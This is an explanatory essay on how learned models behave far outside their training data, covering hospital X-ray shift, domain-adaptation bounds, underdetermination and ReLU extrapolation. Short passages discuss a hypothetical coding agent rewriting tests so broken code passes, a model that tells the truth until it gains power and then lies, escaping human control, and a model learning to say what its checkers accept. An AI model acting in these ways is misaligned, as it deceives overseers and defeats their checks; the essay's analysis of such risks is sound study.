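# How learned models behave far outside their training data, and whether they can be relied on there

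## What counts as far outside the training data

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build one that tells infected lungs from healthy ones, developers choose a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), collect examples labelled with the right answers, and run an optimisation procedure that alters the parameters until the function's answers come close to the right ones. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chat assistants are all built using some version of this process. Such models often do very well on new cases that resemble the examples, but may not on cases that differ from them. Researchers study how models handle these unfamiliar cases under the name out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. This matters in practice because people use models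 in places and for tasks that the examples never covered.

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer, and $L(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows with the error of the model's answer $f(x)$. Given $n$ examples, training searches a family of functions $H$ for the one with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in H}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Applying what a model has learned from its examples to new cases requires an assumption, which Madan (2024) states in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*. The assumption is that the examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution $P$ over pairs of inputs and answers, called the *training distribution*. The average over the examples then approximates the average over everything $P$ could have produced. In Madan's example, a subject line inviting the reader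 to a wedding is much more probable in a collection of personal emails than in one from a workplace, so the two collections come from different distributions even though both consist of English emails.

The *support* of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. This definition is only approximate because every single point in a continuous distribution has probability zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard precise definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. An input or situation is *off-distribution* when the training distribution excludes it or makes it very improbable, and *far* off-distribution when it lies outside the support or nearly so. The definition includes "nearly" because a bell curve gives some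 probability to every stretch of the number line, so its support is the whole line, yet a value forty standard deviations from the mean will never turn up in a sample. Inputs that never turn up add nothing to the average that training minimises, so that average doesn't favour a function that handles them well.

### An X-ray classifier changes hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well a neural network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from an institution not represented in its training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions and trained the model on pooled images from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image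 without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from the third, Indiana University's network.

The mix of patients explains much of this. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so the hospital an image came from is a good predictor of its label. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every image by its hospital scores 0.861 on the pooled test. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, though most regions of the image were enough on their own. Zech and colleagues then built artificial training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals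 had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

This is one case of *distribution shift*, any systematic difference between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Such a shift does not always hurt performance, and a change of hospital is a poor measure of how far a model is from its training data. In the comparisons by Zech and colleagues, models did clearly better at home than outside in only three of five cases, and Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 could plausibly be anything from 0.745 to 0.885. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues,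 2025) tested a model from the inpatients of one Boston hospital on an outpatient population of veterans, 93% of them men. Only two of fourteen findings got worse by a statistically clear margin. The pneumonia score fell from 0.713 to 0.683, a difference that could be due to chance, and four findings, including atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), scored slightly higher among the veterans. The comparison set from the original hospital covered only 293 patients, so the study could have missed moderate drops, but the results do not look like a general collapse.

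### Ways for a situation to be new

The training distribution is the product of two factors, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ describes how often each input occurs and $P(y\mid x)$ describes the right answer given the input. When only $P(x)$ changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons. The rule for the right answer is the same, but the training data contained no inputs of that kind. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two milder changes. In label shift, the answers occur in new proportions (more pneumonia, say) while each class looks the same as before. In sub-population shift, familiar groups appear in a new mixture. If every group was well represented in training, the model has relevant examples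 to draw on, which it lacks for an unseen kind of input. Mount Sinai's archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and a classifier trained only on images from the wards would have had no similar examples in its training data.

An input can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a way the training data doesn't. Madan asks whether a network that has seen Ford Thunderbirds only from the front and Mitsubishi Lancers only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side. The network has seen both the car model and the viewpoint, but the combination lies outside the support of the training data. Madan kept the number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations of category and viewpoint they covered. Networks trained on more combinations were much more accurate on held-out combinations and somewhat less accurate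 on those in training.

The relation between input and right answer may itself change, which is called concept shift. In a small instance from the X-ray study, the software that produced Mount Sinai's labels counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This was a looser standard than at the other two institutions, so the same picture could be positive in one dataset and negative in another. A model can't detect this from the picture. Chen and Xia point out that identifying such a change requires comparing the old and new right answers at the same input. Where the old distribution gives an input no probability, $P(y\mid x)$ can take any value without contradicting anything about $P$, so the comparison has no definite result. For example, if the training population contained no inverted X-rays, the two distributions can't determine whether the relation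 changed for them, though a radiologist may still know the right diagnosis from other knowledge. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbours, and compare the answers across each pair. This yields a definite number, but it requires choosing what "close" means.

An input can be novel just because it is long, which is easy to overlook when every piece of it is ordinary. In one test from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a language model had instructions to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books. The in-distribution passages had 10 to 64 words, and a passage of 128 words already counted as out-of-distribution. The issue is more serious for a system that acts over many steps, because its earlier actions affect its later inputs, and a long run can reach states that no short run does. Developers cannot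 always fix this with more data. Carlsmith notes in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling advanced AI systems, that it may be infeasible to train on enough tasks that take many months each.

Finally, a system may gain new options for action. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formally tests this by training an agent to solve tasks with one set of actions, then giving it actions it has never had, each with some observation (such as a video) of what the action does. The test measures whether the agent can use the new actions well. Carlsmith is concerned with options the system should refuse, above all ones that would let it escape human control. A system can gain new options even when its inputs look familiar. For example, an assistant may read the same sort of email as last week but now have the password to the payroll system.

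### Why "outside" is hard to define

A model whose only input is temperature, trained on values between 0 and 30 degrees, interpolates at 15 and extrapolates at 50. For many measured quantities, this range is usually generalised to the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

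This definition does not work well for the data that modern models use. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that one more point drawn the same way falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. As a rough guide, 100 dimensions require about 11 trillion points. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, and the number of points required has about 460 digits.

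Real images do not fill a ball evenly, but even if they lie on a thin, simple surface, the requirement may be no lighter. It depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues tested a curve with a single degree of freedom winding through a larger space, and the requirement was no lighter there. Using a network's internal representation instead of the pixels doesn't help much either. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers with which a trained network encodes each picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and kept a random few of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the training hull. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

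The theorem doesn't show that networks are reliable far from their training data, because its new points come from the *same* distribution as the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that high-dimensional data concentrate near the boundary of the region they occupy, so even ordinary generalisation takes place outside the hull. For a model trained on one hospital's X-rays, a new X-ray from that hospital and a photograph of a horse are both outside, so being outside the hull isn't evidence about how the model will treat the horse. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" when data have more dimensions than examples. How far outside the hull an input lies may still be informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that for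 CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images, the extent of extrapolation is about 27% of the hull's diameter, and argues that this closeness leaves the model's decision boundaries little room to go wrong.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better geometrical definition of extrapolation, one that tracks how well models generalise. Until it has one, the term is more useful in its everyday sense of extending a pattern from familiar cases to cases beyond them.

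Distance can also be defined by probability instead of geometry, so that an input is far when it is very unlikely under the training distribution, but this requires knowing the distribution. Madan recalls his adviser asking how one could ever describe the distribution of all possible images of dogs. Madan avoided the problem by rendering artificial scenes whose distribution he had set himself. Automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs face the same difficulty and have to use a proxy.

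### Locating a language model's distribution

A language model's first training stage, *pretraining*, consists of predicting text in an enormous and varied collection. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier as an example of a prompt that may be unlikely in such data. A stronger claim than "may be" would be hard to justify, because the question's words are all common, and so are riddles about equal weights. Whether the question counts as new depends on whether we compare its wording, its topic or the reasoning it calls for, and there is no agreed measure for choosing among these. We could use the model's own probability for the text to measure familiarity, but then "unfamiliar" would just mean that the model assigns the text a low probability, which is what we wanted to explain.

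Researchers who need a clear case of out-of-distribution data can construct one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to define for heavily pretrained models, and instead uses a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain practically no spelling mistakes, so typos are new to the model. This setup works only because the experimenters know what was in the training data.

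According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), broad pretraining makes many target situations less unusual for a model because the pretraining data probably included similar language, code or reasoning. For the same reason, a model can look robust on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals, the form of the interaction or some hidden assumption changes. The book lists shifts particular to language models, including new dialects, laws and software tools, longer contexts, and hostile styles of prompting. It also describes a target distribution that keeps changing because the model's outputs influence its users, the users adapt their prompts, and automated evaluators shape the data for the next round of training.

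A language model also has more than one training distribution. After pretraining comes *post-training*, which turns a general language model into an assistant with particular behaviour, using a much smaller and narrower dataset. An input can be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar from the other. A request in a regional dialect may resemble thousands of pages of pretraining text but no conversation in the post-training set. The model would then understand the request, even though the examples that taught it what to refuse included nothing like it. Conversely, the special format in which an assistant calls a software tool is common in post-training data but rare on ordinary web pages. A claim that an input is off-distribution for a language model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which stage of training is meant and whether the concern is the model's competence or its conduct.

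### Failures, and three claims about them

A model is *reliable* if it rarely fails under stated conditions of use, and *robust* if it still rarely fails when those conditions change. The pneumonia classifier was not robust to the move to Indiana, however reliable it was at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Its use of the hospital's identity to make predictions is an example of *misgeneralisation*, behaviour that was right in training but continues in new situations where it is wrong.

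How a model fails matters as much as how often it fails. In an *incompetent failure*, it does something useless, as when the classifier ranks Indiana's patients badly. In a *directed failure*, it skilfully pursues something unintended. For example, a programming agent that learned to make software pass its tests might, when first given permission to edit the tests, rewrite them so that broken code passes. The trouble comes from abilities that still work in the new situation.

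People who say that a model "generalises" may be making any of three claims. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the new situations.

The modest claim is that the model performs well on average, meaning that its expected loss under $Q$ is small. The study of veterans' X-rays is decent evidence of this for most of its fourteen findings. Such evidence is always relative to a particular $Q$, and another hospital has a different $Q$.

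A stronger claim is that severe failures are few, meaning that the probability under $Q$ of a loss above some high threshold is small. Accuracy can hide severe failures because it weights all errors equally. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on small medical image classifiers, reports similar drops in accuracy for two models tested on outside data. A chest X-ray model fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, but it still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, and nearly all its errors were false alarms, which lead to a second look. A skin-lesion model fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from an already poor 45.2% to 18.6%. A missed melanoma can be fatal.

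Some failures cannot be measured safely. Nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to cause a catastrophe to check that it declines, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks confidence is still possible, since he is sure that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also limits the requirement to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that a system actually meets, rather than on every input anyone could devise.

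The strongest claim guarantees that the loss stays below the threshold in every situation in some set, however often each situation occurs. Such a claim has to specify which changes it covers. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that if the relation between inputs and right answers can change arbitrarily, no system that learns from examples can be robust, because the change happens outside anything the system learned from. A bound on average error is a weaker claim, but it still requires assumptions. Chen and Xia derive one that holds when the old and new supports do not overlap, assuming that the model's output and the loss change only gradually as the input changes. Calculating the bound takes labelled data from the new setting, so it cannot help with a situation that nobody has sampled yet.

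## Why training data do not determine behaviour far away

Any guarantee about a setting that nobody has sampled has to rest partly on assumptions, because many different rules fit the same training examples and give different answers elsewhere. Suppose a model has to learn the function sin(x) from examples with x between −π and π. One good approximation on that interval is the ninth-order Taylor polynomial:

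$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Inside the interval the two curves never differ by more than 0.007, but outside it they separate quickly. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use this pair to work out how much the training data can reveal. Suppose each measurement equals the true curve plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square gap between the two candidate curves over the training inputs. Someone who knows both candidates sees $n$ measurements and has to decide which curve produced them. Any test they use has some probability of being right when the first curve is the true one and some probability when the second is. The smaller of these is at most

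$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the sine and the polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0016. If the noise is 0.1, a hundred measurements allow at most a 53% chance of the right answer and a thousand allow 60%, when guessing gives 50%. Reaching 95% takes at least 42,000 measurements. The limit applies equally to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to test a model fitted to the rest, because the held-back data come from the same interval. By contrast, a single measurement at x = 5 would almost certainly settle the matter, since the gap there is about ten times the noise.

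The obstacle in this example is noise, which enough data will overcome, but some pairs of functions can't be told apart with any amount of data from the training interval. For example, suppose one function is zero everywhere, and another is zero up to the edge of the interval and then rises in a straight line. They are identical on the interval, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and the limit is 50% regardless of the number or precision of the measurements. The same is true if the second function rises at a different slope, falls or oscillates beyond the interval. For any bounded training interval, infinitely many functions agree within any chosen tolerance on the interval and differ by any chosen amount outside it.

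### Grue emeralds and free lunches

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about inductive reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

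Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means "blue if examined before the date, otherwise green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen". Goodman thought that we rightly prefer "green" because people have long used it in predictions. That is a fact about our habits, so it doesn't tell us how a neural network will generalise.

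The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, are machine learning's version of this. If there are ten possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the training set covers seven of them, there are eight ways to fill in the other three answers. Any prediction about an unseen input is right in exactly four of the eight. If all eight are equally likely, every learning algorithm therefore averages 50% on unseen inputs, including one that predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests.

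As Aguilar and colleagues point out, no real problem is like this, because real inputs carry information about one another. Assuming that similar inputs usually have similar answers is enough to avoid the theorem and make interpolation possible. This assumption does not help choose between the sine and the polynomial, which are both smooth and have short formulas, but a little data from just outside the interval does. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials in which a selection procedure had to pick the right description of a sine curve from four candidates. Cross-validation inside the interval picked it 244 times and chose a polynomial the other 56 times. Scoring the candidates on a thin strip just past the edge picked it every time. This test only rules out alternatives that start to diverge within the strip, so a rule that changes further out, as grue does, would pass it.

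### A bound on error in a new domain

If the old and new settings are related, how much can performance in one tell us about the other? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider yes-or-no classification with a *source* domain $S$, which supplies labelled examples, and a *target* domain $T$, where people will use the classifier. The classifier $h$ belongs to some family $H$. For every $h$ in the family,

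$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The left side is the target error, the share of target cases that $h$ gets wrong. (The published theorem estimates the middle term on the right from samples, which adds a correction that shrinks as the samples grow.)

The first term on the right, $\epsilon_S(h)$, is the source error, which ordinary testing measures.

The second term is half the *divergence* between the domains. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The half-divergence is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair in $H$, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is large when two classifiers can agree on almost all source inputs but disagree on almost all target inputs, much like the sine and the polynomial. Estimating it requires inputs from both domains but no labels.

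The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint hypothesis, the classifier in $H$ for which that sum is smallest. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $H$ does well in both domains, and training on the source can't be expected to find a good one for the target.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint hypothesis. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on target inputs. By definition, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most the half-divergence. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error plus the half-divergence plus $\lambda$, the sum of the source and target errors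 of $h^*$.

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 2%, the half-divergence is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.03. Its target error is then at most 10%, which is a useful guarantee. If the half-divergence is 0.9 instead, the bound is 92% before adding $\lambda$ and 95% after, while tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. At that half-divergence, if $\lambda$ is above 0.08, the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't rule out any error rate.

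Values this high are normal for flexible models. If $H$ contains a classifier that recognises which domain an input came from, and another that always answers "no", the two disagree on nearly all inputs from one domain and almost none from the other. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals almost never confused NIH with Mount Sinai, so for a family containing both such a network and the constant classifier, the half-divergence between those hospitals would be close to 1. For a pneumonia model trained at one and used at the other, the error bound would then be near 100%, which is too high to rule out a disaster. The model might still do well, and some models in that study showed no clear drop outside their own hospitals.

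We could reduce the divergence by choosing a smaller family $H$, since fewer pairs of classifiers could then disagree. But a smaller family may not contain a classifier that works in both domains, and $\lambda$ would then go up. Choosing $H$ well therefore requires knowledge of how the domains are related. We also can't check the choice by computing $\lambda$, because that requires correct answers from the target domain.

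### What the impossibility theorems exclude

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that some of these conditions are necessary whatever the algorithm, in the following setting. Answers are yes or no. The learner gets labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. It succeeds if, with high probability, its target error is close to that of the best classifier in a given family. The number of examples it needs may depend on the required closeness and probability, but the same number must work for every pair of domains that satisfies the stated assumptions.

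The theorems concern three assumptions: covariate shift (only the inputs change), a small divergence and a small $\lambda$. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together guarantee success, as the bound implies, but covariate shift with only one of them does not. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learner's error can then exceed one half with probability above one half.

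Twelve evenly spaced points on a line illustrate the first result. The odd-numbered points are the target, where the answer is always "yes", and the even-numbered points are the source, where it is always "no". Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point belongs to both domains and so none can have a different answer in each. The divergence is small for threshold rules ("yes" to the left of some cut, "no" to the right), because any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of both sets, and adding points makes it as small as we like. Yet a learner trained on the source sees only "no" answers, so it will learn to answer "no" and be wrong about the target. No threshold does well on both sets, and even the best has error rates that add up to 5/6. Giving each domain a tiny probability of producing the other's points would make their supports the same, but the difficulty would remain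 because a sample of any fixed size would probably include none of those points.

Importance weighting, a popular technique, gives more influence to training examples that look typical of the target. It multiplies each example's loss by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the input's probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain. Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors constructed pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. Reweighting also cannot account for target inputs that the source never produces, because there are no training examples of them to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such inputs are typical of modern high-dimensional problems.

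Another technique trains a network to encode both domains alike, in the hope that a classifier that works on the source domain will also work on the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the classifier has a low error on the source but still fails on the target. This could happen with Mount Sinai's inverted X-rays if an encoding matched the overall spread of light and dark in inverted and ordinary images but treated air in one as bone in the other.

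These worst-case results mean that no algorithm can succeed on *every* pair of domains meeting the assumptions. The paper that proves them also notes that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) finds that even under stronger assumptions, where the domains are closely related and a small family of classifiers contains a perfect one for the target, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also finds settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

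### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

The most direct assumption is a choice of coordinates, or *feature map*. The model can be given the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x. This pair is a point on a circle, and it travels all the way round as x runs from −π to π. Every other value of x lands on a part of the circle that the training data already cover, so extrapolation along the line becomes interpolation on the circle. For example, 2π lands on the same point as 0. The function is also now just the first coordinate, so a linear model can recover it from two noise-free examples.

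Aguilar and colleagues trained the same kind of network once with x as input and once with the circle coordinates. Inside the interval, the average error was 0.3% for both. Between π and 3π, it was 155.9% for the network that received x and still 0.3% for the one that received the circle coordinates. The second network did well because the researchers had in effect built in the assumption that the function repeats. If the true function had been the polynomial, that network's predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

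Good performance on the training interval doesn't show that such an assumption is right. In a related experiment with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues supplied coordinates whose frequency was wrong by 10%. These gave a lower error than the exact coordinates inside the training region (0.004 compared with 0.008), but a much higher error outside it (0.258 compared with 0.008). Even the exact coordinates are not always enough. In the same experiments, the number of examples needed to cover the circle coordinates grew roughly as $4^d$ for $d$ periodic inputs, which is about a million for ten.

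Scientific laws can supply a feature map too. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted a linear model in these coordinates to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance. For 481 planets further out, its error was 3.8%. A neural network that received the untransformed numbers had an error of 79.0%, and one that received the logarithms still had 60.9%. The coordinates help only if the model also extrapolates linearly, and how a network extrapolates depends on its architecture and training.

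A known *symmetry* works in a similar way. It is a change $g$ to the input that does not change the right answer, so $f(g(x))=f(x)$. For example, $g$ might shift a picture a few pixels to the left. A model with this property built in extends each training example to all its shifted copies, including those the training distribution never produces. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, observe that for such a model the boundary of the support is only precise up to the symmetry. The symmetry must actually hold for the task, and turning digits upside down would not qualify because it makes a 6 into a 9.

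Assumptions about *causal structure* require data from several environments. The assumption is that real causes keep the same relation to the answer in every environment, while accidental correlations change. Ranking X-rays by hospital worked well on the pooled data of Zech and colleagues, but within either hospital it cannot distinguish one patient from another. A learner restricted to rules that work within each hospital would discard it. This restriction excludes only accidental correlations that vary among the training environments. If every hospital in the training data used the same brand of scanner, a rule that depended on the brand could survive.

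Useful answers at a moderate distance from the training data seem not to require exact assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals, and it scored an AUC of 0.754 at another hospital that stained its slides differently. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised this to 0.984, but a cruder correction that only standardised each image's colour channels raised it to 0.987. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, and that built-in symmetries work only where a designer supplied the right structure. This may be correct for exact answers at any distance.

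Pretraining can also supply an assumption that nobody chose. TimesFM is a forecasting model pretrained on many time series. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it the sine on the training interval, with no special coordinates, its error outside that interval was only 8.9%. When they gave it the polynomial instead, it still forecast a sine, and its error was 99.8%. A bias toward repeating patterns probably helps with most real series, but the polynomial was an exception, and the input did not reveal that.

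### Whether alignment is a feasible goal

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from underdetermination. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 opinion essay for Scientific American, he argues that alignment, meaning AI behaviour guided by human values, is not a feasible goal. People can place a language model in an unlimited number of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. No safety test has covered a model that really has power over humanity. Arvan compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both fit all the evidence before that date, so he concludes that no research can reveal which one the model learned until it is too late. That date has passed, but the same argument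 can be made with a later one. He thinks we can get adequate behaviour from AI only in the ways we get it from people, through policing, military force and social incentives.

The second rule is grue in another form, and Arvan is right that behavioural tests alone can't logically exclude it. But the evidence that bridges stand up and that police deter crime also comes entirely from the past. If underdetermination made confidence impossible, we couldn't be confident in either of these, or in Arvan's own remedy. The fact that nobody can prove a model's alignment by testing also doesn't show that the model is misaligned, or that developers can't build an aligned one.

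Training data can fit more than one rule, but a trained model computes one particular function, which its parameters fix completely. Researchers can in principle study those parameters, and a model that follows the midnight rule has to represent the date or the change in its power somehow. Arvan replies that such inspection also yields only limited evidence. That is true of current methods, but it depends on how good the methods are and doesn't follow from the fact that two rules fit the same behaviour.

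In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) distinguish checking whether an AI model is aligned from building one that is, two problems that Arvan's essay conflates. They argue that no procedure can decide, for an *arbitrary* model, whether its outputs satisfy a given alignment criterion. This follows from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. They also argue that developers could build provably aligned systems out of operations that are themselves provably aligned, since people can write some correct programs even if they can't check every program. It is much harder to say whether anybody could write down a suitable criterion, or build something as capable as a modern language model this way, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle either question.

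The more common reply is that the world isn't adversarial and that learning favours simple functions. Nobody arranges hospitals to defeat a classifier, as the points on that line were arranged, and there is no reason for a model to acquire a clause about midnight when it fits the data equally well without one. I think this reply is strong against arbitrary alternatives. A century contains about 53 million minutes, so a learner that favours short descriptions would give very little weight to a rule that switches from truth to lies at any particular minute. But there are also 53 million such rules, and together they could have considerable weight unless the switch itself makes the description much longer.

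The reply is much weaker when the alternatives are also simple. The sine and the polynomial are both simple, for example, and which counts as simpler depends on the coordinates, as Goodman would have predicted. Training may also fail to find the right rule even when the network can represent it. In one experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, networks with adjustable periodic features could have represented the exact rhythm of a sequence but did not reliably learn it. The simple rule is also sometimes wrong, as when the pneumonia classifier used the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

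A better example than Arvan's would therefore leave out the date and compare "tell the truth" with "say what the people checking will accept as true". Neither rule contains an arbitrary switch, and they differ only where the checkers make mistakes. A preference for simplicity gives no clear reason to expect a model to learn the first rule, and training may favour the second if the checkers make mistakes. The assumption that the world isn't adversarial is also weaker here, because some users deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Which rule a model has learned depends on the details of its training and architecture, so finding out requires evidence about actual networks.

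## What neural networks compute on distant inputs

For one common type of neural network, the architecture alone determines the general shape of the output far from the training data. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the *bias*), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is the function max(0, t), called the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU. The units are arranged in layers, each layer feeds its outputs to the next, and the final layer omits the ReLU.

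Here is a network with one input and two such units:

$$g(x)=0.5\,\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)$$

Below x = 0 both units output zero, and so does the network. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, and the output is 0.5x. Above 1 both are active, and the output is 0.5x + (x − 1) = 1.5x − 1. The function consists of straight segments with a bend wherever a unit switches on. No other unit adds a bend, so the last segment continues for all larger x.

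Larger networks work the same way. Each ReLU either passes its total on unchanged or replaces it with zero. When the pattern of active units is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is $Vx+a$ for some fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and a straight line that leaves a convex region never comes back to it. Since $N$ units have at most $2^N$ patterns, there are finitely many regions. A ray from any starting point can pass through each region only once, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the output changes at a constant rate along the ray. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for rays from the origin, including for networks with convolutional layers,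 pooling and skip connections.

### Straight lines just outside the data

This argument doesn't establish where the last bend is, and a network with millions of units could in principle keep bending far beyond its data. But in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the networks they trained became almost straight just outside the training range. They trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside that range, along directions from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also proved that, for two-layer networks, the slope along any direction settles to a constant, with a deviation that shrinks like 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes the *neural tangent kernel regime*, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular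 scale, and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Ordinary networks of various widths and depths behaved the same way in the experiments.

A ReLU network can't continue a curve far outside its training data. Xu and colleagues trained such networks on quadratics, cosines and square roots, and all of them failed there. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a network that learns x² from values of x between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network that matches it there continues along roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The gap then widens without limit. GELU, a smoother unit used in many transformers, has the same problem. A network of 64 GELU units returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. The output of a sigmoid unit levels off, and a network of sigmoid units also levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.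 The three networks fitted the training interval almost equally well, and the type of unit determined how each went wrong outside it.

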